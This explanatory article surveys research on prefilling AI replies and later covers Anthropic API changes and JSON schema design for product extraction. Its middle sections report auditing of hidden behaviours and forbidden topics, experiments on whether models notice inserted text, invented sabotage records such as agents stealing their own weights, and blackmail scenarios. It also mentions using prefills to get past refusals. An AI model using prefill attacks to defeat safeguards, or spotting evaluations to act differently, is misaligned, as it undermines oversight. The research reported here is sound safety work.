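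Models can also confess to behaviours they don't have. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, the starting point for *AuditBench*'s main models, with questions about four of the hidden behaviours. The model hadn't been trained in any of them, but it falsely confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, depending on the behaviour. Two Qwen models did so on no more than 2.5%. A prefill that begins a confession could easily raise these rates, so an auditor should try the same prefill on a model without the suspected behaviour.

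False statements are easier to spot when the auditor already knows the facts. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions on subjects that Chinese models tend to censor, such as the Tiananmen Square protests, and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts. Starting the reply with a rephrasing of the question made both models reveal more true facts, but the smaller one also made more false statements.

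Another opening, which started a user's turn for the model to complete, made its answers less accurate than ordinary questioning did. The most productive prefill dropped the chat format and presented a transcript in which a "Chinese AI" had avoided the question and an "Unbiased AI" was about to answer. Its advantage came partly from longer answers. The model sometimes included false claims as examples of what a censored AI would say, and an automatic search could count these as the model's own answer. No method tested, including fine-tuning for honesty, eliminated false answers.

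Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, reduced false positives by checking every result without the prefill. Their program starts the model's reply with words such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes (1)" and collects the topics that follow. The model then writes six requests about each new topic and receives them as ordinary prompts. The program records the topic as forbidden only if the model fails to cooperate at least half the time. It then starts another search from each confirmed topic.

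The published training data for Tülu 3 covers 36 kinds of request that the model should decline. On a small version of the model, this method found 30 of them, according to the paper's breakdown by category (the abstract gives 31). Asking the model directly for forbidden topics, then running the same kind of check, found 28 with fewer prompts, so the prefill helped little on this model. These figures don't show how many of the topics the model listed failed the check.

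The prefill was more useful on a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Rager and colleagues inserted the opening into the model's thinking and uncovered political censorship that direct questions had not revealed. They then examined a version that Perplexity had retrained to remove the censorship. At full precision, it answered questions on the political topics they had found, but it refused ten groups of topics again when they compressed it by storing its weights as 8-bit numbers. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's public service had been running the compressed version, and the company fixed the problem in April 2025.

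## Experiments on whether a model notices an opening it did not write

Prefills are useful in tests because they put a model into situations it would rarely reach by itself. For example, an experimenter can test whether a model would continue an act of sabotage by writing the first steps into its earlier turns. The test relies on the model treating the inserted text as its own. If the model can tell that someone else wrote the text, a harmless continuation may show only that it rejected the insertion, not how it would behave after starting the sabotage itself.

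Inserted tokens carry no label, so a model has to infer that someone else wrote them. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, call this ability prefill awareness and measure it in two ways. Detection means the model reports, when asked, that someone inserted text into its replies. Resistance means its continuation moves away from the inserted text and back towards its usual answer, whether or not it mentions the insertion.

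### Inserted opinions

The main experiment used harmless preferences, so that models wouldn't reject the inserted text just because it was dangerous. GPT-5 wrote roughly 1,500 questions, such as whether indie games or blockbuster games are better, each in seven wordings. The team kept a question for a model only if that model chose the same option all seven times, which left 652 questions for Claude Opus 4.5.

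The team inserted text in three places. In the first version, the reply began with reasoning inside a visible thinking block, and in the second, it began with 15 to 30 words of an answer. Both passages stopped mid-sentence for the model to continue. In the third, they made up a complete earlier reply, and the user then asked for a final choice. Afterwards, they asked the model whether anyone had inserted any of its text, and it had to answer immediately, without reasoning. GPT-5 judged whether the model had resisted.

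Balanced accuracy averages the share of tampered replies that the model flags and the share of untampered replies that it accepts. A model that always gives the same answer therefore scores 50%. Opus 4.5 scored 67.6% when the inserted thinking argued against its preference, and it resisted that thinking 48.6% of the time. It never flagged an untampered reply, so its score means it caught about 35% of the insertions.

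| Where the opposing text was | Flagged | Flagged but followed | Resisted without flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 35% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus followed most of the inserted opinions that it later flagged at the start of its answer, which is also where a format prefix goes. It may have noticed these insertions only when the question made it look back, in which case noticing them could not have affected what it had already written. Four of the eight models tested, including Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek V3, flagged almost nothing.

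### Why detection and resistance differ

For the Claude models, detection depended mostly on the style of the inserted passage, while resistance depended on the opinion it expressed. Wang and colleagues had other models rephrase the passages without changing the argument. For Opus 4.5, rephrasing multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 but made little difference to resistance. Passages that argued against the model's preference multiplied the odds of resistance by 32 and the odds of detection by only 1.7. Gemini 3 Flash differed from the Claude models in that its detection depended on the opinion and not on the style.

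A model can therefore resist an opening without noticing that it was inserted. If it strongly prefers one option, it may return to that option after any opening. On questions about ethics and power-seeking, Opus resisted 86.8% of the inserted thinking that opposed its view, but its balanced accuracy at detecting insertions fell to 52.7%, close to chance. It usually treated the inserted passage as a leading question or its own mistake.

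Detection didn't show that Opus recognised another author either, because in the main results Opus had written the inserted passages itself, in separate runs where it was told to argue for a given option. When the team also gave it five of its ordinary replies to imitate, detection fell from 34% to 6% for passages inserted in its thinking and to zero in the other two places. So an experimenter can make a prefill much harder to detect by matching the model's usual style.

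### Cues that the test adds by accident

Some of the cues came from the format of the test. Wang and colleagues could not insert text into Claude's hidden reasoning, so they put a thinking tag in the visible reply, where Opus rarely writes one for casual questions. When Opus could reason before deciding, it mentioned an unusual structure, mainly this tag, in 97% of its explanations for flagging inserted thinking. The tag alone probably wasn't enough for Opus to flag a reply, since the published examples of untampered replies also contain it. But the result suggests that an unexpected format can reveal an insertion even if the words are plausible.

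Another experiment asked models whether they had written saved conversations and task records, and here the test software added a less obvious cue. The software, an open-source program called Inspect, could add a hidden tag containing an encoded message number to the end of each GPT-5.2 reply it reloaded. Inspect's transcript viewer did not show the tag, but the model being tested received it. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited the tag as evidence that it hadn't written the text.

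On ordinary chats, Opus attributed the text to someone else 34% of the time with the tags and 10% without them. On 47 programming tasks, the rate was 43% with the tags and 51% without, a difference of only four tasks. On a third set, the rate barely changed. An experimenter who looked only at the readable transcript could have wrongly concluded from the chat results that Opus could sense whether it had written the text.

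Success at a task could also lead a model to misidentify who had done it. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed Claude Sonnet 4.5's successful programming work as its own and added, "I remember the whole thinking process."

The results also depended on how the final question was asked. Opus's balanced accuracy on opposing thinking reached 96% when the model could reason before answering, and fell below the standard result when the question did not mention inserted text. The 67.6% result is therefore not a fixed limit on what the model can detect.

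### When nobody asks

Wang and colleagues also ran the kind of sabotage test described above, using 500 invented records of AI agents doing things such as stealing their own weights. They presented these records to models as the models' own earlier actions. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misbehaviour about 94% of the time. When the team asked Opus 4.5 about the earlier messages, it disowned 88% of them. The team had no examples of Opus really misbehaving like this, so they couldn't measure how often it would disown actions it had taken itself. A model could behave well on this test because it has good values, because it recognises that the records were inserted, or both.

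In a further experiment, the team replaced one assistant turn in each of 198 conversations and tested 14 models. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best at rating which turns were inserted, with an AUROC of 0.80. When the models only had to continue the conversation, each mentioned tampering less than 1% of the time, and they were about equally likely to carry on as normal with or without a replaced turn.

Open-weight reasoning models did worse at noticing changes to their thinking. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested four of them on science, general knowledge and maths questions in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* Even when warned that someone might have edited their reasoning, the models were usually only slightly better than chance, and when the second half of the reasoning was missing, the difference was often not significant. Without the warning, they were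 at chance. They were no better at spotting changes to their own reasoning than to another model's. Napa and colleagues expected the leading closed models to do best but could not test them, because outsiders can't insert thinking into those models.

An insertion can give misleading results even if the model never reports it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences expressing doubts or ethical concerns into the reasoning of models in scenarios where they might blackmail someone or expose private information. Sentences written by hand or copied from other contexts changed the outcome little. When the researchers resampled the reasoning at that point and kept sentences with the intended meaning, the effects were much larger, and in some cases the blackmail or exposure stopped entirely. A test that used only handwritten sentences would have underestimated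 how much such thoughts can affect the decision.

### Confidence after a model's own text

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) checked models' next-token probabilities for signs that they recognise their own writing, instead of asking them. They measured entropy, which is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability and higher when many tokens are plausible. Five chat models each processed their own replies to 20 prompts and the other four models' replies to the same prompts. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own replies.

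The difference in entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 nats (units based on natural logarithms) for models with around 70 billion parameters, and close to zero for models with about 2 billion. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B showed no difference. The paper's main result is that entropy is three to four times lower on a model's own text, but some of its comparisons also change the format. For example, the chat version of Llama had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 on web pages without chat markers.

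What looks like self-recognition may be partly a reaction to surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave a token before seeing it. A model's own text is mostly low in surprise because it consists mostly of tokens to which the model gave high probability. Asvin G. and Lindsey found a pattern in Llama's activations that tracks surprise. Steering the activations towards high surprise raised the entropy of the next prediction, and steering towards low surprise reduced it. Steering along a similar pattern for entropy had almost no effect.

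They next tested openings of a few words. The opening "Haggis is" fits the prompt "Describe haggis", but after "Think of a food" it may conflict with the food the model was about to choose. In all eight such pairs of prompts, the chat model's entropy over the rest of the reply was higher when the opening followed the open-ended prompt. The base model showed the reverse, so the greater freedom of the open-ended prompt does not by itself explain the result.

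Llama could also report these insertions when the system prompt warned that they were possible. To find out how, the experimenters edited the stored information about the user's message that the model uses when processing later tokens. For example, when the user's message was "Think of a food" and the inserted opening was "Haggis is", they replaced the message's stored information with that from "Describe haggis". In the five topics where Llama reliably detected short openings, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" was between 0.56 and 0.99 before the edit. Afterwards, it was 0.16 for chemical elements and below 0.01 for the other four.

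The opposite edit made the model wrongly flag answers it had written freely. This worked in all eight subjects, but in three only when the experimenters made the edit later than the first generated token.

These edits worked even after the model had finished its answer, which suggests that it compares its intended topic with what it wrote only when it has to give a verdict. The part of the edit related to surprise had no effect by itself, while the rest reproduced the full effect, so the verdict and the rise in entropy seem to come from different mechanisms. A model may therefore deny that anyone inserted text even when the insertion changed its probabilities.

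### Openings as short as a brace

No published experiment appears to have inserted only a brace, or another short, neutral opening, and asked the model whether it wrote that opening. "Haggis is" is short but commits the model to a topic. In the earlier *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey replaced Claude's whole reply with a random word and then asked whether it had meant to write that word. Claude models usually called the word an accident. When the experimenters added the word's concept to the activations from before the reply, Claude Opus 4.1 more often said it had meant to write the word. A model can therefore disown a very short insertion, but a random word is more conspicuous than a neutral opening.

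Short texts usually give little evidence of who wrote them. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, tested three detectors of machine-written text. At a false-alarm rate of about 5%, the best caught 10.5% of machine-written passages of 10 tokens and 59% of those with 200. Detectors trained for short text can do better, reaching an AUROC of about 0.85 on 25 characters of scientific writing in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026). However, *Know Thyself?* (2025) found that most models got worse at identifying their own text as it got longer.

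For a brace, the model's own expectations probably matter more than length. Asvin G. and Lindsey tested this with single tokens placed at the start of Llama's reply, some likely and some unlikely. If H is the entropy before the token and S is the token's surprise, the relative change in entropy was roughly

ΔH / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

where a and β are constants fitted to the data. The positive a means that more surprising tokens led to higher entropy afterwards. In chat, β was strongly negative, so entropy fell after a token that was only as surprising as expected. They drew the tokens from the model's own distribution and measured only the next prediction, so the experiment says nothing about whether the model would report an insertion.

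By this reasoning, a brace should have little effect of this kind when the user has asked for JSON and the model would almost certainly have begun with one anyway. If the inserted tokens are exactly those the model would have generated, as with the seven-token opening in *Reading Decisions Before Spans*, the model's input is the same as in a free reply, so it cannot detect the insertion. After a casual question such as "Tea or coffee?", a brace would be a surprising opening, and the format could reveal the insertion just as the visible thinking tag did. An experimenter could test this by asking the model about replies with an inserted brace and about replies where it generated the brace itself. If it disowned both equally often, it would be reacting to the JSON rather than the insertion.

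## What deployed systems allow and what their makers advise

Developers can use a format prefix only with models that accept one, and Anthropic's newest models don't. Provider documentation is good evidence of what an API accepts and what the company recommends, but much weaker evidence of why a method works, because companies often give advice without publishing the tests behind it.

### Anthropic's withdrawal of prefills

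Anthropic used to recommend prefills for tasks like the SmartHome Mini extraction. Its older guide showed developers how to start the reply with a brace, and *Increase output consistency* listed prefilling alongside exact format instructions, worked examples and retrieved documents. In November 2025, Anthropic launched schema enforcement for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 (*Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform*, 2025). Both models still accepted prefills, so for a while developers could use either method.

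According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the Claude 4.6 models, Claude Mythos Preview and later models return an error if the conversation ends with a partly written assistant message. Earlier models still accept one, and developers can still put assistant messages elsewhere in the conversation.

Anthropic says it stopped accepting prefills in newer models because these models are more capable and follow instructions better, so most tasks that used prefills no longer need them. The experiments covered so far neither confirm nor contradict this. Claude Haiku 4.5 began every first attempt in Verma's test with a code fence, but it is one of the older models that still accept prefills.

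Anthropic lists five common uses of prefills and suggests a replacement for each.

| What developers used the prefill for | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|
| Forcing JSON, another format or a category label | Structured outputs, a tool with a fixed list of labels, or a plain request with retries |
| Skipping introductory text | An instruction in the system prompt, with any leftover introduction removed afterwards |
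| Steering around unnecessary refusals | A clear request in the user's message |
| Continuing an interrupted reply | A user message that quotes where the reply ended and asks the model to continue |
| Repeating reminders in long conversations | Reminders in the user's turn, or information supplied through tools |

Most of these replacements turn a prefix into a request, which the model can ignore.

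On refusals, Anthropic explains that Claude has become much better at refusing only when it should. The entry shows that developers used prefills to get past refusals they considered mistaken. They may have used sentences agreeing to the request, so the entry doesn't show that an opening brace was enough. Withdrawing prefills also stops API users from supplying the start of a harmful answer, the attack that exposed shallow safety alignment, but Anthropic doesn't give this as a reason.

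The change also prevents outside researchers from using Anthropic's API to test how its newest models continue from an opening brace, an admission or the first words of a refusal. They can still replace a finished earlier turn. On Claude Fable 5.2, however, the API returns an error if a developer edits an earlier message and then sends back thinking that came after it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. The developer can have the API drop that thinking instead, but the model then continues without it.

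### Forced tool calls

Developers who could no longer use prefills could still define a tool such as `record_product` and force the model to call it. Anthropic began to remove forced tool calls in September 2026 with Claude Fable 5.1. The dates in the table come from Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*.

| Model | Launch in 2026 | Prefill | Forced tool call | Can a developer turn off thinking before the reply? |
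|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9 | Error | Accepted | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June 30 | Error | Accepted | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | Error | Accepted | Yes, except at the two highest effort levels |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 1 | Error | Error | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 22 | Error | Error | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September 28 | Error | Error | Yes, except at the two highest effort levels |
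| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | Error | Error | No |

In *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic explains that the restriction exists because a forced call would skip the model's thinking, and the model would then write its working into the tool's arguments, lowering their quality. This agrees with the accuracy experiments, in which models often did worse when they had to reason and fill in a format at the same time. Anthropic gives no measurements, so it is reporting experience with its own model rather than a new result.

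The same explanation fits Claude Opus 5.5, which doesn't let developers force a call or disable thinking, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. It fits Sonnet 5.5 less well, because developers can't force a call even if they turn off the thinking that model does before it replies. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* states the restriction without giving a reason.

Current Claude models adjust how much they think to the difficulty of the request and an effort setting, so even when thinking is "always on", they may answer an easy question directly. Opus 5.5, for example, might skip thinking when asked to copy a price from an advertisement. Fable 5.2, however, thinks before almost every reply at its default effort level and above.

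Anthropic recommends letting the model decide whether to call a tool, rather than forcing it to. It also recommends turning on strict mode, so that any call fits the schema, and stating in the prompt when to use the tool. These settings don't guarantee that the model will make a call, so a program that uses `record_product` must also handle an answer in prose.

Some developers will get the new error without having chosen an Anthropic setting. LiteLLM, which lets developers send requests to several companies' models through one interface, translates OpenAI's "required" option for tools into an Anthropic setting that Fable 5 accepted but Fable 5.1 rejects.

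### Other providers and open-weight models

Prefills remain available elsewhere. Moonshot AI documents them for Kimi K3, and Groq documents them for models it hosts. Developers who run their own copy of an open-weight model, for instance with Hugging Face's library, control the whole sequence of tokens, so they can start the reply with anything and no provider can remove that option.

In its guide to the older GPT-5.5, OpenAI advises developers to remove schema definitions from the prompt where possible and use Structured Outputs instead. This advice is consistent with *Capacity, Not Format*, in which a long schema in the prompt made two earlier OpenAI models much less accurate at maths. But moving a schema into an API setting doesn't necessarily hide it from the model, as Anthropic's added system prompt shows.

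### Where the reasoning goes

The results of the accuracy experiments support letting a model reason before it fills in the answer. On current Claude models, the natural place for this reasoning is the thinking before the reply, because Anthropic's mask doesn't restrict the thinking.

Adding a reasoning field to the JSON, the remedy in the research literature, is riskier than it was in 2024, when OpenAI used `reasoning_steps` in its announcement. Anthropic warns that a field asking for the model's thinking or step-by-step reasoning might cause a refusal, and advises asking for a short explanation instead. The refusal category is `reasoning_extraction`, which covers requests for the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in its visible reply.

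Field order can cause a less visible problem. Anthropic's service writes all required fields before optional ones, whatever their order in the schema. If a schema lists an optional `explanation` before a required `answer`, the model would still write the answer first, the same order that accompanied GPT-3.5's sharp drop in accuracy on the Last Letter task. Making both fields required keeps the explanation first.

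Anthropic also treats the combination of JSON and reasoning as needing separate advice for at least one current model. Its index of prompting guides lists "JSON output on reasoning tasks" among the ways Sonnet 5.5 differs from Sonnet 5, along with running without up-front thinking. Developers can't tell from this entry alone whether Sonnet 5.5 is better or worse at such tasks, so they have reason to compare the two models on their own questions before switching.

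### Declining outside the schema

A schema that requires a name, size, price and colour has no obvious place for a refusal. If a service enforced it without exception, a model that should decline would have to invent a product or put the refusal in the `name` field. Providers avoid this by reporting refusals separately from the data.

When OpenAI introduced Structured Outputs in 2024, it added a `refusal` field to the API's response so that a program can detect a refusal without trying to parse it as JSON. Anthropic uses the stop reason, a label on each reply that shows why generation ended. If Claude declines for safety reasons, the stop reason is `refusal`. The request still returns the HTTP status code for success (200), so software that checks only for failed requests would miss the refusal.

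A second label names the policy area. For Sonnet 5.5, the categories include cyber harm, biological harm, help with developing competing AI models, and reasoning extraction. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless work can trigger another category, `general_harms`. An optional setting lets the API automatically retry some refused requests on another model, but for Sonnet 5.5 only those in the cyber and competing-model categories.

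Safety classifiers, rather than the model's own opening words, trigger some of these refusals. Anthropic says such classifiers check requests to Fable 5 and also run while it generates a reply. A classifier that checks only the request would give the same result whether the reply began with "I" or a brace. So the experiments on refusal openings, which mostly used open-weight models without such classifiers, may overstate how much an opening could change a deployed service's behaviour.

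None of this covers abstention. A missing price is not a safety matter, so there is no reason for the API to set the stop reason to `refusal`. The schema itself has to let the model omit the price.

### When structured output can still fail

Some of the exceptions Anthropic lists are easier to detect than others. When the length limit cuts an object short, the stop reason is `max_tokens`. A change in capitalization, such as "Conversation Topic 3" where the schema has "Conversation topic 3", produces no error or special stop reason, so a program that compares the strings exactly would reject or misfile a correct answer.

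The length limit has become easier to reach because it includes thinking. On Fable 5.2, a request with a low limit can end before the model writes any visible text, so the program receives no JSON. Telling Fable 5.1 to answer without deliberating usually prevented this, but in Anthropic's tests, such an instruction didn't stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above.

The service also doesn't support some rules that a developer might put in a schema, including minimum and maximum values for numbers and length limits for text. Most of Anthropic's programming libraries remove these rules from the schema and add them to the field's description. The mask would then allow a negative price even if the developer had set a minimum of zero, although some of the libraries check the finished reply against the original rules.

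Organizations that manage their own encryption keys can't use structured outputs with Fable 5.2, which also rejects prefills and forced tool calls. That leaves them to ask the model for the format they want and, as Anthropic advises, validate the output in their own code.

### The product extraction, redesigned

The original call specified JSON and started the reply with a brace, but left the model to choose the field names and types and decide how to handle missing details. The version below is for Claude Opus 5.5, which doesn't accept prefills or forced tool calls.

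The developer sends the advertisement with a short request to extract the product's details and to use null for anything the advertisement doesn't state. The request also turns on structured outputs with this schema:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "name": {"type": ["string", "null"]},
    "size": {"type": ["string", "null"]},
    "price_status": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["stated", "not_stated", "unclear"]
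    },
    "price_quote": {"type": ["string", "null"]},
    "price_usd": {"type": ["number", "null"]},
    "colors": {"type": "array", "items": {"type": "string"}}
  },
  "required": ["name", "size", "price_status",
               "price_quote", "price_usd", "colors"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

For the SmartHome Mini, a correct reply would give the price status as `stated`, the quotation as "$49.99", the price as the number 49.99, and the colours as a list of black and white.

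The schema has no reasoning field. Opus 5.5 can think before it writes the object, and Lee and colleagues found that turning on thinking improved results for more combinations of model, task and format than it worsened. Leaving the field out also avoids a `reasoning_extraction` refusal. If a model can't think first, the developer could use two-pass generation for harder extractions, such as working out a price after several discounts.

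The price can be null because, in Usman's test, GPT-5.5 invented an answer every time the schema allowed no alternative. Every field is required, which keeps the status ahead of the price. The status values contain no spaces because the capitalization errors typically affect a word that follows a space.

A quotation before the price gives the program something to check. Anthropic recommends a similar step for long documents, which is to ask Claude to quote the relevant passages first. Anthropic's built-in citations don't work with JSON outputs, so the schema needs its own field for the quotation.

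When the reply arrives, the program reads the stop reason before it tries to parse anything.

| Result | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Stop reason is `refusal` | Records the category and sends the item to another model or a person |
| Stop reason is `max_tokens` | Discards the partial object and retries with a higher limit |
| Reply is complete but fails a check | Retries once, then sends the item to a person |
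| Reply is complete and passes every check | Stores the values |

Discarding a partial object is safer than repairing it. If the intended price is $49.99 but the reply stops after `"price_usd": 49`, software that adds the missing brace would produce valid JSON with the wrong price.

The program checks the values because valid JSON often contains wrong ones, as GPT-5.4's results on *The Structured Output Benchmark* showed. It searches the advertisement for the quotation, converts it to a number and compares that number with `price_usd`. It rejects a negative price, which the mask would allow, and any object whose status contradicts the price, such as `not_stated` with 49.99. It also looks for each colour in the text. If the model had written 94.99 in `price_usd`, the comparison would fail, and if it had also changed the quotation to match, the search would fail.

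These checks would still miss some errors. In an advertisement that reads "was $59.99, now $49.99", a model could quote the old price accurately and copy it into the price field. A developer would find such mistakes only by comparing a sample of results with the advertisements by hand. That sample should include advertisements without a price, because the open models in Usman's test often invented answers even when the schema gave them an alternative.
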